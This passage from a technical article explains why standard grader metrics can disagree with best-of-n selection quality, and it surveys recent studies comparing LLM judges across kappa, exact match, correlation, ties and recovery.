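The lenient grader comes first on three metrics and last on the other three. Which ranking is right depends on what the grader is used for. The lenient grader is terrible for estimating a pass rate, because it passes 84% of answers when only 50% should pass. The noisy grader misjudges 15% of answers, but its false positives and false negatives cancel, so its pass rate is exactly right on average. The rarely wrong grader passes 50.5%. The noisy grader is therefore the best of the three for estimating a pass rate, although no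 metric in the table puts it alone in first place.

### Where the figures come from

The noisy grader's scores have a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, and their covariance with V is 1, so the Pearson correlation is 1/√1.25 = 0.894. The other rank and accuracy figures for this grader follow from that number. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, collect the standard formulas for normally distributed scores with correlation ρ:

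probability that both values are above average = ¼ × (1 + (2/π) arcsin ρ)

Spearman = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

Kendall = (2/π) arcsin ρ

Both values are below average as often as both are above it, so thresholded accuracy is twice the first expression, or 0.852. The Spearman formula gives 0.886. Kendall's tau is 0.705, so pairwise accuracy, (τ + 1)/2, is 0.852. This matches thresholded accuracy because the pass mark is at the average. The difference between two answers' scores correlates with the difference in their true quality as strongly as a single answer's score correlates with its true quality. A grader is therefore as likely to order a pair correctly as to put one answer on the correct side of the mark.

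The lenient grader always scores 1 point too high, so its RMSE is 1. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of its scores or their correlation with V. The grader makes the wrong pass/fail decision only when V lies between −1 and 0, which happens 34.1% of the time.

For the rarely wrong grader, half of the overrated answers deserved a pass anyway, so only 0.5% of all verdicts are wrong. The RMSE is √(0.01 × 5²) = 0.5, the same as the noisy grader's. The errors have a variance of 25 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.2475, so the Pearson correlation is 1/√1.2475 = 0.895. (It rounds to 0.90 in the table, but the difference from 0.894 is trivial.)

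These errors barely change the rank metrics. An extra 5 points moves an answer almost to the top of the list. Because the overrated answers are a random selection, their average squared change in rank is about n²/3, where n is the number of answers. The shortcut formula for Spearman then gives about 1 − 6 × 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.98. For pairwise accuracy, 1.98% of pairs contain exactly one overrated answer. The grader almost always ranks that answer first, which is wrong about half the time, so it misorders about 0.99% of pairs.

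The average calibration gap is the equivalent of ECE for numerical scores. Answers that the noisy grader scores u have an average quality of 0.8u, because extreme scores partly reflect luck. The gap at that score is therefore 0.2 × |u|, and since |u| averages 0.89, the average gap is 0.18. For the rarely wrong grader, the gap at any score is 5 times the share of answers at that score that are overrated. Across all answers that share is 1%, so the average gap is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05.

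The gap is small on average but very uneven across answers. Among answers scoring above 4, more than 99% are overrated, and the gap is close to 5. Best-of-n selects for these high-scoring answers.

### Letting each grader pick

A perfect grader would always pick the truly best of n answers. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral for the average quality of that answer, which can be called e_n:

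e_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of answers at quality x, Φ(x) is the chance that another answer is worse, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the others are worse. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results up to n = 200, including 1.03 for n = 4. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 at n = 1,000.

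The lenient grader achieves these values because it puts every answer in the right order. Sriraman and Block (2026) use the same kind of case in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* to argue against judging reward models by squared error, since a grader with no pairwise error can still have a squared error of any size.

The noisy grader's winner has an average score of √1.25 × e_n, and its true quality is on average 0.8 times its score. Its average true quality is therefore 0.894 × e_n, which is the Pearson correlation times the best possible result. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) credits this finding to Brogden, who showed in 1949, in work on personnel selection, that under normality the gain from selection is proportional to the correlation.

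The rarely wrong grader's result depends on whether the n candidates include an overrated answer. There is a 0.99ⁿ chance that they don't, in which case the grader picks the best one. If exactly one is overrated, the grader nearly always picks it, and that answer's average quality is 0, no better than a random pick. With four candidates, there is a 96% chance that none is overrated, so the average quality of the grader's pick is about 0.96 × 1.03 = 0.99.

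With 1,000 candidate answers, about ten are overrated. Their extra 5 points put them above nearly all the others, so the grader in effect chooses the best of those ten and ignores the 990 it scored correctly. The best of ten has an average quality of 1.54, or 1.51 after allowing for variation in the number of overrated answers.

The table shows the average true quality of the chosen answer:

| Candidates (n) | Noisy | Lenient | Rarely wrong |
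|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 1.42 | 1.59 | 1.42 |
| 12 | 1.46 | 1.63 | 1.45 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 1.97 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 230 | 2.50 | 2.79 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 1.51 |

The noisy grader and the rarely wrong grader swap ranks between n = 11 and n = 12. The noisy grader achieves 89.4% of the best possible result at every n, while the rarely wrong grader achieves roughly 0.99ⁿ of it, so the two are equal at n = 11.1. More exactly, the rarely wrong grader achieves 1.424 and the noisy grader 1.419 at n = 11, compared with 1.449 and 1.457 at n = 12.

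The rarely wrong grader's results are best at around n = 25 and then get worse until about n = 230. By then there is a 90% chance of at least one overrated answer, but there are usually only two or three overrated answers to choose between. Quality recovers as n grows further because the best of many overrated answers is quite good. The recovery is slow, and even with ten billion candidates this grader would still be slightly behind, at 5.71 against 5.77.

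Every metric in the first table ranks the rarely wrong grader level with or above the noisy one. Someone who used any of these metrics to choose between them would pick the worse grader for heavy selection. At n = 1,000, the rarely wrong grader loses 1.74 points compared with a perfect grader, while the noisy grader loses 0.34.

The metrics are accurate for light selection. At n = 2, the grader only has to order one pair, and the three graders finish in order of pairwise accuracy. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) makes the same distinction for tasks with right and wrong answers. Moving from one candidate to two helps if correct answers outscore incorrect ones more than half the time, but with many candidates the result depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the more extreme high scores.

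### Which part of the scores best-of-n uses

The switch at n = 12 is easier to understand with a formula that Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use to study best-of-n. Let u be an answer's position in the score ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at that position. An answer at position u beats one other candidate with probability u, and beats all n − 1 of them with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so

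average true quality of the pick = ∫ Q(u) × n uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

At n = 1 every position counts equally. As n rises, the top positions count for more. The top 1% carries 1 − 0.99ⁿ of the weight, which is 4% at n = 4, about half at n = 64 and 63% at n = 100. For the rarely wrong grader, nearly all the overrated answers are in that top 1%, so average quality there is close to 0 instead of the 2.7 it would be with a perfect grader.

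Gui and colleagues also use the formula to put an upper bound on the effect of a hidden flaw. If two graders have the same curve Q except in the top share δ of positions, their results can differ by at most the full range of true quality times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A flaw confined to the top 1% therefore has little effect until n is somewhere near 100. In the example, the flaw matters at a smaller n because the noisy grader's results are fairly close to the flawed grader's, so a small loss is enough to change their order.

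### Equal correlation, unequal losses

Viola gives a smaller example of the problem seen with the two graders whose correlation was about 0.89. An evaluator has to pick one of three robot policies for each of three tasks. Two evaluators both have a correlation of about 0.954 with the real success rates. One picks the best policy on two of the tasks and loses an average of 6.7 percentage points of success, while the other never picks the best policy and loses an average of 20 points. Much of their correlation comes from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing a policy for a given task.

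Viola then examines how bad the choices could be when only the correlation and the number of policies are known. With a correlation of 0.9 and fifteen or more policies, they could be as bad as the outcome scale allows. This worst case covers every possible evaluator, including unrealistic ones. Viola shows that evaluators with small, normally distributed random errors do far better, but a reported correlation of 0.9 could come from either kind of evaluator.

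RMSE has a similar problem. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a reward model has a fixed mean squared error on ordinary outputs, the loss from best-of-n can grow roughly as √(n × mean squared error). The proof uses misjudged outputs that the generating model rarely produces. The noisy grader and the rarely wrong one both have a mean squared error of 0.25, but the noisy grader's error is spread over all the answers, so its loss grows slowly.

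### When the overrated answers are bad ones

The answers that the rarely wrong grader overrates are of average quality, which limits the harm. Suppose instead that the 1% are bad, with V = −3, and that the grader scores everything else correctly. An overestimate of 5 would raise their scores only to 2. With 1,000 candidates, an ordinary answer would almost always score higher, so the flaw would rarely do harm. But an overestimate of 10 would raise their scores to 7, above practically every ordinary answer.

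The average quality of the pick is then

0.99ⁿ × e_n − 3 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

It starts at −0.03 with a single answer, rises to 1.11 at n = 11 and falls below its starting value at n = 58. At n = 100 it is −0.98, and at n = 1,000 it is almost −3. Someone who drew 1,000 answers and trusted this grader would get a bad answer almost every time, even though the model produces one only 1% of the time.

This grader still looks good on most of the metrics. Its thresholded accuracy (99%), pairwise accuracy (98%), Spearman correlation (0.94) and calibration gap (0.10) are all better than the noisy grader's. This time, RMSE and Pearson do show a problem, at 1.0 and 0.62. But if the bad answers are rarer, at 0.25% of the total, RMSE is back to 0.5 and Pearson is 0.88, close to the noisy grader's values, while the average quality of the pick at n = 1,000 is still about −2.5.

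### What the example leaves out

All the answers in the example respond to one prompt, but a real test sample usually mixes answers to many prompts. Suppose the rarely wrong grader added 5 points to every answer on 1% of prompts, instead of to 1% of the answers on each prompt. Every figure in the first table would stay the same over a mixed sample. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so the extra points would cancel out and the grader would always pick the best answer. The same figures could therefore come from a harmless flaw or a serious one.

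Except in the variant with bad answers, the errors are also independent of true quality. Real graders may be less reliable on some kinds of answer than on others. Gui and colleagues simulated graders with normal errors that were largest on the worst answers. In four of six such settings, the quality of the picked answer peaked and then fell as n rose to 512, and in the most severe case the pick was worse than a random one. One of the failing graders had a rank accuracy of 0.83, which would look respectable in a validation report. So a grader can fail under selection without rare, huge errors, and the noisy grader's steady 89.4% depends on its noise being equally large for all answers.

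The 1% and the 5 points are arbitrary, and they don't show how often real graders behave like this. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 model-task combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. All six were on the same set of programming problems. This suggests such failures are uncommon at moderate n, although pools of 32 answers can't show what would happen with 1,000.

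Finally, the model in the example isn't being trained, so overrated answers remain 1% of what it writes, however often the grader picks them. Training on the same scores would make such answers more common if the model could learn to produce them, so the best-of-n figures can't be used to predict the results of training.

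## How far do real judges change places when the metric changes?

The graders in the last section had errors chosen to make the metrics disagree. Real LLM judges also change places, but often by small margins. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. One benchmark, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons between two chat answers, with labels from human experts. For each judge, the study reports Cohen's kappa and exact match, which is the share of verdicts that match the human label. The table shows six judges, with their ranks among all 21 in brackets. The last column gives kappa on JudgeBench, another of the benchmarks.

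| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 (1) | 0.484 (4) | 0.782 (3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 (2) | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 (6) | 0.440 (13) | 0.633 (8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 (7) | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.830 (14) | 0.451 (9) | 0.487 (14) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.828 (16) | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) |

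Switching from exact match to kappa on MT-Bench moves Claude Sonnet 4 down seven places and GPT-4.1 up five. The same four judges fill the bottom four places under both metrics, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.89.

These moves look larger than they are because the scores are so close. The top seven judges on exact match are within one percentage point of each other, and the judges in 8th to 17th place on kappa are within 0.021. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals because, they say, the scores describe the whole benchmark and aren't estimates from a sample. That is reasonable if only those 2,391 comparisons matter, but estimating how the judges would do on similar material requires a margin of error. For an accuracy of 84% on that many independent items, the margin is about ±1.5 points. The margin on the difference between two judges can be smaller, because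 they make many of the same mistakes. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of the items, it is about ±1.3 points, which is still larger than Claude Sonnet 4.6's 0.8-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.

### Ties explain about half of the gap between exact match and kappa

On MT-Bench, kappa is 34 to 41 points lower than exact match for every judge. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the correction for chance, but the arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.70. The paper treats MT-Bench as having three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which would put chance agreement near one third and kappa at 0.77, but it reports a kappa of 0.511.

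The likely reason is that exact match leaves out every comparison that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 implies that the judge agreed with people on 67.4% of all comparisons. Ties would then account for 17.5 points of the drop, from 84.9% to 67.4%, and the chance correction for the other 16.3. This split is an inference from the published figures, but RewardBench, the third benchmark, supports it. Every pair there has a preferred answer, so there are no human ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match is 0.956, which would give a kappa of 0.91 with two balanced labels, close to the reported 0.898.

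The paper also incorrectly says that balanced labels raise chance agreement. For a given number of labels, chance agreement is lowest when all are equally common, and this minimum is lower with three labels than with two. At equal accuracy, the chance correction should therefore be smaller on MT-Bench than on RewardBench.

Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 6th to 13th is probably due more to ties than to chance. Its exact match is slightly higher than Llama 3.3 70B's, but its kappa implies agreement on 62.7% of all comparisons, compared with 64.3% for Llama. A fair comparison of exact match and kappa requires calculating both on the same items.

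### Changing the benchmark moves judges further

Llama 3.3 70B's fall from 5th to 20th comes from a change of benchmark, since the metric is kappa in both cases. MT-Bench records which chat answer people preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, where one answer is objectively correct. Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th with the same change.

Within JudgeBench, switching from exact match to kappa moves no judge by more than three places. Kappas are much more spread out there, from 0.27 to 0.88, than on MT-Bench, where they run from 0.38 to 0.51. Sampling error can't explain Llama's fall, because Llama matches the JudgeBench label on 66% of items, with a margin of error of about ±5 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matches it on 96%. Llama's exact position is less certain, since the six lowest judges are all within about five points of each other. Norman and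 colleagues switched off or restricted the reasoning of models that normally think before answering, so those models might rank differently in ordinary use.

### A repeatable judge can still be biased

Some developers check a judge by running it several times on the same items. Qwen 3 8B has the highest test-retest reliability in the study, at 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts on every run. It is also the most biased of the 21 judges towards one position. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders, and it picked the answer in one particular position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would do so half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash comes second on both measures, with a reliability of 0.988 and a rate of about 63%. But repeatability doesn't imply bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the third-highest reliability and the highest kappa on MT-Bench.

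The position-bias figure can hide how often a judge changes its verdict. Minimax M2.7 picks each position almost equally often, but reversing the order changes its verdict on 18.1% of items, nearly as many as for Qwen 3 8B (18.9%). Its changes go in both directions, so they cancel out in the position-bias figure. Some would probably happen even without reversing the order, because its test-retest reliability is the lowest in the group.

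### Close marks in the wrong order

Absolute error and rank order can disagree much more than exact match and kappa do. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 55 scripts of five short physics essays each, and compared the results with the average of five human markers. The models were far too harsh at first. After the researchers gave them marking guidance and five example scripts with marks, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 points out of 100 to 3.2. Gemini 3 Pro went from the largest error of the five (25.1) to the second smallest (3.4).

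After seeing the examples, the models were no better at telling good essays from bad ones. Spearman's correlation with the human average was 0.09 before the examples (95% interval −0.17 to 0.34) and 0.03 after (−0.22 to 0.28). The examples had mainly shown the models which marks were normal. A marker who read nothing and gave every essay the same mark, the overall human average, would have had an even lower absolute error, roughly 2.3 points judging by how much the human marks varied and how little the markers agreed.

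In one case from the same study, absolute error got worse but the ranking of answers changed much less. On 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions, giving the models a deliberately wrong solution raised their combined error from 13% of the available marks to 32%. Spearman's correlation fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. This fall is modest but real, since the intervals (0.83 to 0.87 and 0.75 to 0.79) don't overlap.

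Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar split in 258 essays by English learners. They tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation. One of them, Jev, matched the human raters' level on only 13% of ratings, while the other, Perplexity's Decider, matched it on 47%. Jev's weighted kappa was also much lower, at 0.15 against 0.42. But their Spearman correlations with the essays' overall scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.74. Jev placed essays about one level too low on average, which sharply lowers exact agreement but barely affects the order.

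*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human scores with those of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on 242 conversations with customer-service voice agents. For safety around irreversible actions in telecom conversations, people gave the agents an average of 0.99, while GPT-4.1 gave 0.20 and GPT-5 gave 0.19. Singh and colleagues suggest that the judges were inconsistent about whether passing a risky request to a human was the safe choice or a failure.

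In the retail conversations, GPT-5 comes first on Pearson's correlation with the human scores (0.94 against 0.91) and GPT-4.1 comes first on Spearman's (0.62 against 0.54). This swap is weak evidence about either judge, because each correlation has only ten data points. These are average scores on ten quality measures, so the correlation can't show whether a judge recognises a good conversation. One measure, the number of turns needed to recover from an error, has far larger values than the rest. Without it, the Pearson correlations fall to 0.76 and 0.70.

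### The most accurate judge with the most false credit

Rao and Callison-Burch also report several pass/fail metrics for the same judges. The table covers 819 verdicts on students' chemistry answers, of which teaching assistants had passed 59.5%.

| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Share of bad items passed | Pass rate compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 0.59 | 32.2% | +7.0 points |
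| Decider | 80.3% | 0.59 | 28.6% | +3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 0.56 | 30.4% | +3.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 0.54 | 30.1% | +2.2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 0.52 | 21.1% | −6.9 points |

Kappa ranks the judges in the same order as accuracy, but ranking them by false positives or by distance from the human pass rate changes the order a lot. Jev has the highest accuracy but wrongly passes the most items, and its pass rate is the furthest from the human one. Gemini has the lowest accuracy but wrongly passes the fewest items. Luna is fourth on accuracy but would give the best estimate of the pass rate.

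Sampling error probably doesn't explain the reversal between Jev and Gemini. Jev's lead in accuracy is still significant after a correction for the 27 comparisons in its group. Jev passed 107 bad items and Gemini passed 70, a difference of about three standard errors if the verdicts are independent. Verdicts on the same answer aren't independent, so this estimate is only approximate, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

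A judge's strictness can also depend on the material. On health questions, Luna passed 40% of items, while physicians passed 54%. It had the lowest accuracy and the fewest false positives of the five judges tested on those questions.

### Judges that leave pairs undecided

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested 32 combinations of model and instructions on documents averaging about 9,250 tokens. Qwen3-Max with reference material had the highest average accuracy, but Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, had the highest average rank correlation (Spearman) when given a rubric and run with its thinking mode off. These averages cover different datasets, but the leader still changes with the metric on the four sets of scores that have both. There, Qwen3-Max ranked first on accuracy (0.675) and third on Spearman (0.549), while Qwen3-32B ranked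 16th on accuracy (0.577) and first on Spearman (0.565).

One of the four shows how ties may cause this. Each judge ranked the structure of four scientific surveys on each of 41 topics. Qwen3-Max ordered 82% of pairs correctly and Qwen3-32B only 60%, but Qwen3-32B had the higher Kendall correlation, 0.67 against 0.64. These figures are consistent with Qwen3-32B tying about a third of the pairs and reversing only 6%, while Qwen3-Max tied almost none and reversed 18%. Accuracy counts an unwarranted tie as a full mistake, while Kendall's tau-b penalises it less than a reversal.

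Failed judgments could produce a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues count them as wrong when calculating accuracy, and some judges returned no verdict because the documents were too long. In either case, the smaller model may be worse at reaching a decision but no worse at ordering the pairs it does decide.

Its first place on Spearman is uncertain. It leads Qwen3-Max by 0.016, and each correlation in the structure ranking comes from just four surveys. If such correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.5 across topics, their average over 41 topics has a standard error of about 0.08, which is larger than the lead.

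### How human disagreement moves the yardstick

An agreement score also depends on how much the human raters agree with one another and how the evaluator combines their ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined AI judges of software engineering work. In one dataset, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28 between Mistral Large and the students' median rating, and 0.23 among the students themselves, so the model seems to outperform people.

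This comparison is unfair to the students because a median of nine ratings is less noisy than any single rating, and so is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. Agreement between two individual students averaged 0.18, compared with 0.11 between the model and a student. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.01 to 0.16, so the students are probably ahead, but a difference of zero can't be ruled out.

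A standard formula shows how much pooling can add. If equally reliable raters correlate with each other at r, one rater's correlation with the average of K others is

r√K / √(1 + (K − 1)r)

With r = 0.2 and eight others, this is 0.37, although nobody has become a better rater.

The formula also changes how to interpret the physics essay results. Pairs of human markers had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.054, so another human's expected correlation with the average of five markers is about 0.11. The models scored 0.09 before they saw any examples, which is little evidence that they order essays worse than people do. The low correlation mostly shows that these human marks can't be used to identify a good judge.

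Looking only at the items people dispute gives AI judges another false advantage. On code summaries where three raters all gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, and a human's was about 0. But choosing items because the raters disagree guarantees that those raters will look bad. He et al. checked this by treating one human as the judge and picking the items on which the other two disagreed. The human "judge" then led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo measured in the same way.

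The choice of human benchmark can also change how the judges rank. On the readability data, Mistral Large agrees most with the median human rating of the four models tested, at 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score 0.17 to 0.19. He et al. also propose a score that compares a judge with each rater separately and gives more weight to items on which the raters agree. It equals 0 for random scoring and 1 for human-level agreement. Mistral Large ranks last on this score, at 0.82 against 0.85 to 0.88 for the others. Its interval runs from 0.64 to 1.05 and overlaps all the others, so the change in ranking could easily be noise.

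### Which changes of place are real

The rubric-judge study gives the clearest evidence of how often a difference between two judges holds up. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev's accuracy with that of three LLM judges on nine datasets, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole answers. In 8 of the 27 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, and 4 of those differences remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. In another 8, the judges were within five points of each other with reasonable confidence. The remaining 11 were inconclusive, though a leaderboard would still have ranked the judges in each pair.

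A judge's rank is sometimes well supported on one metric but not on another. On a set of 25 dialogues, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the smallest average error of seven judge versions (two each for Jev and Decider, plus the three LLM judges) but ranked sixth on Spearman correlation with overall quality. Its average error is significantly lower than Jev's, even after the correction. But its Spearman correlation of 0.68 has an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.85, which easily overlaps the 0.65 to 0.92 of the top-ranked DeepSeek.

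Judges can also give different verdicts when they grade the same item twice, and resampling the items doesn't capture this variation. In a check of 82 items, Luna repeated its verdict on only 71.

More data can remove an apparent reversal. Rao and Callison-Burch asked Jev about the chemistry answers once with the definitions of "met" and "unmet" that the LLM judges received and once with only the bare criterion. On the 819 verdicts, the bare version was less accurate (69% against 81%) but seemed better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.077 against 0.096. On the full set of 8,392 verdicts, the accuracy gap was still 10 points, but both versions had a calibration error of 0.089.

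## Does overall agreement show whether a grader can pick the best answer?

Like the robot evaluators in Viola's example, a grader can get a high correlation on answers pooled from many prompts just by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers. Recognising those prompts doesn't help it pick the best answer to any one of them.

Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true quality scores of 9 and 7, and two answers to a hard prompt have 3 and 1. A grader scores the first two 7 and 9, and the other two 1 and 3. Across all four answers, the Pearson correlation between the grader's scores and true quality is 0.8, yet the grader picks the worse answer for both prompts.

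When every prompt has the same number of answers, the covariance behind that figure splits exactly into two parts:

cov(U, V) = covariance of the prompt averages + average covariance within a prompt

The prompt averages are 8 and 2 for both the grader and true quality, so the first part is 9. Within each prompt, the grader ranks the answers in reverse, so the second part is −1. The total is 8, and dividing by the product of the two standard deviations (√10 each) gives a correlation of 0.8.

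This effect is extreme for some translation graders. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 graders with expert scores for English–German translations. One grader reads only the source text, so it gives every translation of that text the same score. Its pooled correlation with the expert scores is 0.26, higher than the 0.15 for BLEU, an old metric based on word overlap with a reference translation. Within a source text, its correlation is 0, while BLEU's is 0.20. Dilanni and Deutsch propose correlating the score differences between translations of the same text. This removes the effect of the text and still gives large differences more weight, but one extreme score can distort the result.

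### A correlation of 0.47 and a fifth of the possible gain

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much this matters for an LLM judge. GPT-5 scored four answers from 0 to 100 for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three of the four came from the same Llama model, so the choices were often close. The judge's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27.

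Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The split above then becomes

pooled r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × between-prompt r + √(0.26 × 0.19) × within-prompt r

The last term is 0.22 × 0.27, or 0.06. By this calculation, about 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from identifying which prompts have good answers. With the same variance shares, a judge with a perfect within-prompt correlation would reach only 0.63 if it identified those prompts no better.

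Landesberg measures the judge's usefulness by recovery, the share of the possible gain that it achieves:

recovery = (average quality of the grader's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

Recovery is 0% for random picking, 100% for perfect picking, and negative for a grader that does worse than random. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). The model found the best answer on 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

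In the earlier worked example, the noisy grader's recovery equalled its correlation. GPT-5's recovery was below the 27% this rule predicts, which Landesberg attributes to ties and to departures from the normal distributions the rule assumes.

### Ties hide some of what a judge can tell

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, it gave both answers the same score. The reference scores tied in 16% of pairs. If the top answers tie, the system has to pick one at random.

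Landesberg also asked GPT-5 to compare answers directly in 7,000 pairs whose answers it had already scored separately. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and recovery in this best-of-2 test rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the reference rated one answer higher, the direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could therefore tell many answers apart even though it had given them the same score. The recovery figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

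This gain may not carry over to choices among more answers. In a best-of-4 test on 40 prompts, GPT-5's recovery was 68.6% when it compared every pair of answers and 79.8% when it scored each answer separately. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, the figures were 12.3% and 26.2%. These samples are small, and 79.8% is so far above GPT-5's 21.0% on the main benchmark that the 40 prompts are probably not representative of the 5,000 prompts in the main benchmark.

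Breaking ties isn't enough by itself. In another test, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but GPT-5 found the best answer only three percentage points more often.

### When pooled correlation still picks the right judge

Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
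|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Pooled correlation overstates how well each judge picks the best answer, but it ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does, whereas within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Pooled correlation would therefore have been good enough for choosing among these five judges, probably because judges that are better at recognising good prompts also tend to be better at recognising good answers.

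The pooled figure is a much less reliable forecast for a different set of answers. In a pilot with 24 prompts, one model wrote all four answers to each prompt and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. GPT-4.1-mini had a pooled correlation of 0.70, higher than in the table, but its recovery was only 2.2%. With so few prompts, the exact recovery figure means little, but a pooled correlation of 0.70 clearly didn't guarantee useful picks.

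Recovery also depends on which answers are in the test. Adding the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main benchmark raised GPT-5's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. To measure recovery, an evaluator should therefore use answers that are as similar to each other as those the grader will choose between.

Recalibrating the scores doesn't solve the problem. A correction that preserved the scores' order raised the five judges' pooled correlation by about 23% on average, but slightly lowered recovery, by 0.3 percentage points.

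### Mistakes on close pairs

Measuring pairwise accuracy within each prompt removes the effect of easy and hard prompts, but it counts every pair equally. Landesberg gives an example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Suppose one grader puts the 0.90 answer first and reverses the other three, while a second grader orders those three correctly but puts the 0.90 answer last. Both get three of the six pairs right. The first grader has a recovery of 100%, while the second has −27% because it picks the 0.70 answer, which is slightly worse than the average of the four.

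Brocai and Becker (2026) make a similar argument in *Pair Difficulty Matters* about using a judge to rank many texts. In the Bradley–Terry model they start from, the better of two texts wins 52.5% of the time when the gap in strength is 0.1, so a wrong verdict is barely evidence against the judge. When the gap is 3, the better text wins 95% of the time, so a wrong verdict is strong evidence. Pairwise agreement counts both mistakes equally, although confusing two texts of similar strength damages a ranking much less than confusing a good text with a poor one.

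Brocai and Becker tested this with simulated judges that all agreed with a simulated human on exactly 60% of pairs. Some judges made their mistakes evenly across all pairs, while others made more of them on pairs far apart in quality. The larger the share of a judge's mistakes that fell on those pairs, the worse its ranking matched the correct one. The effect is smaller when agreement is above 60%, because all the judges then get closer to the correct ranking.

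Brocai and Becker then had six fairly small language models compare pairs of real texts, showing each pair in both orders. They used 200 texts from each of two collections. CLEAR consists of school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and ASAP 2.0 consists of student essays that people had marked from 1 to 6.

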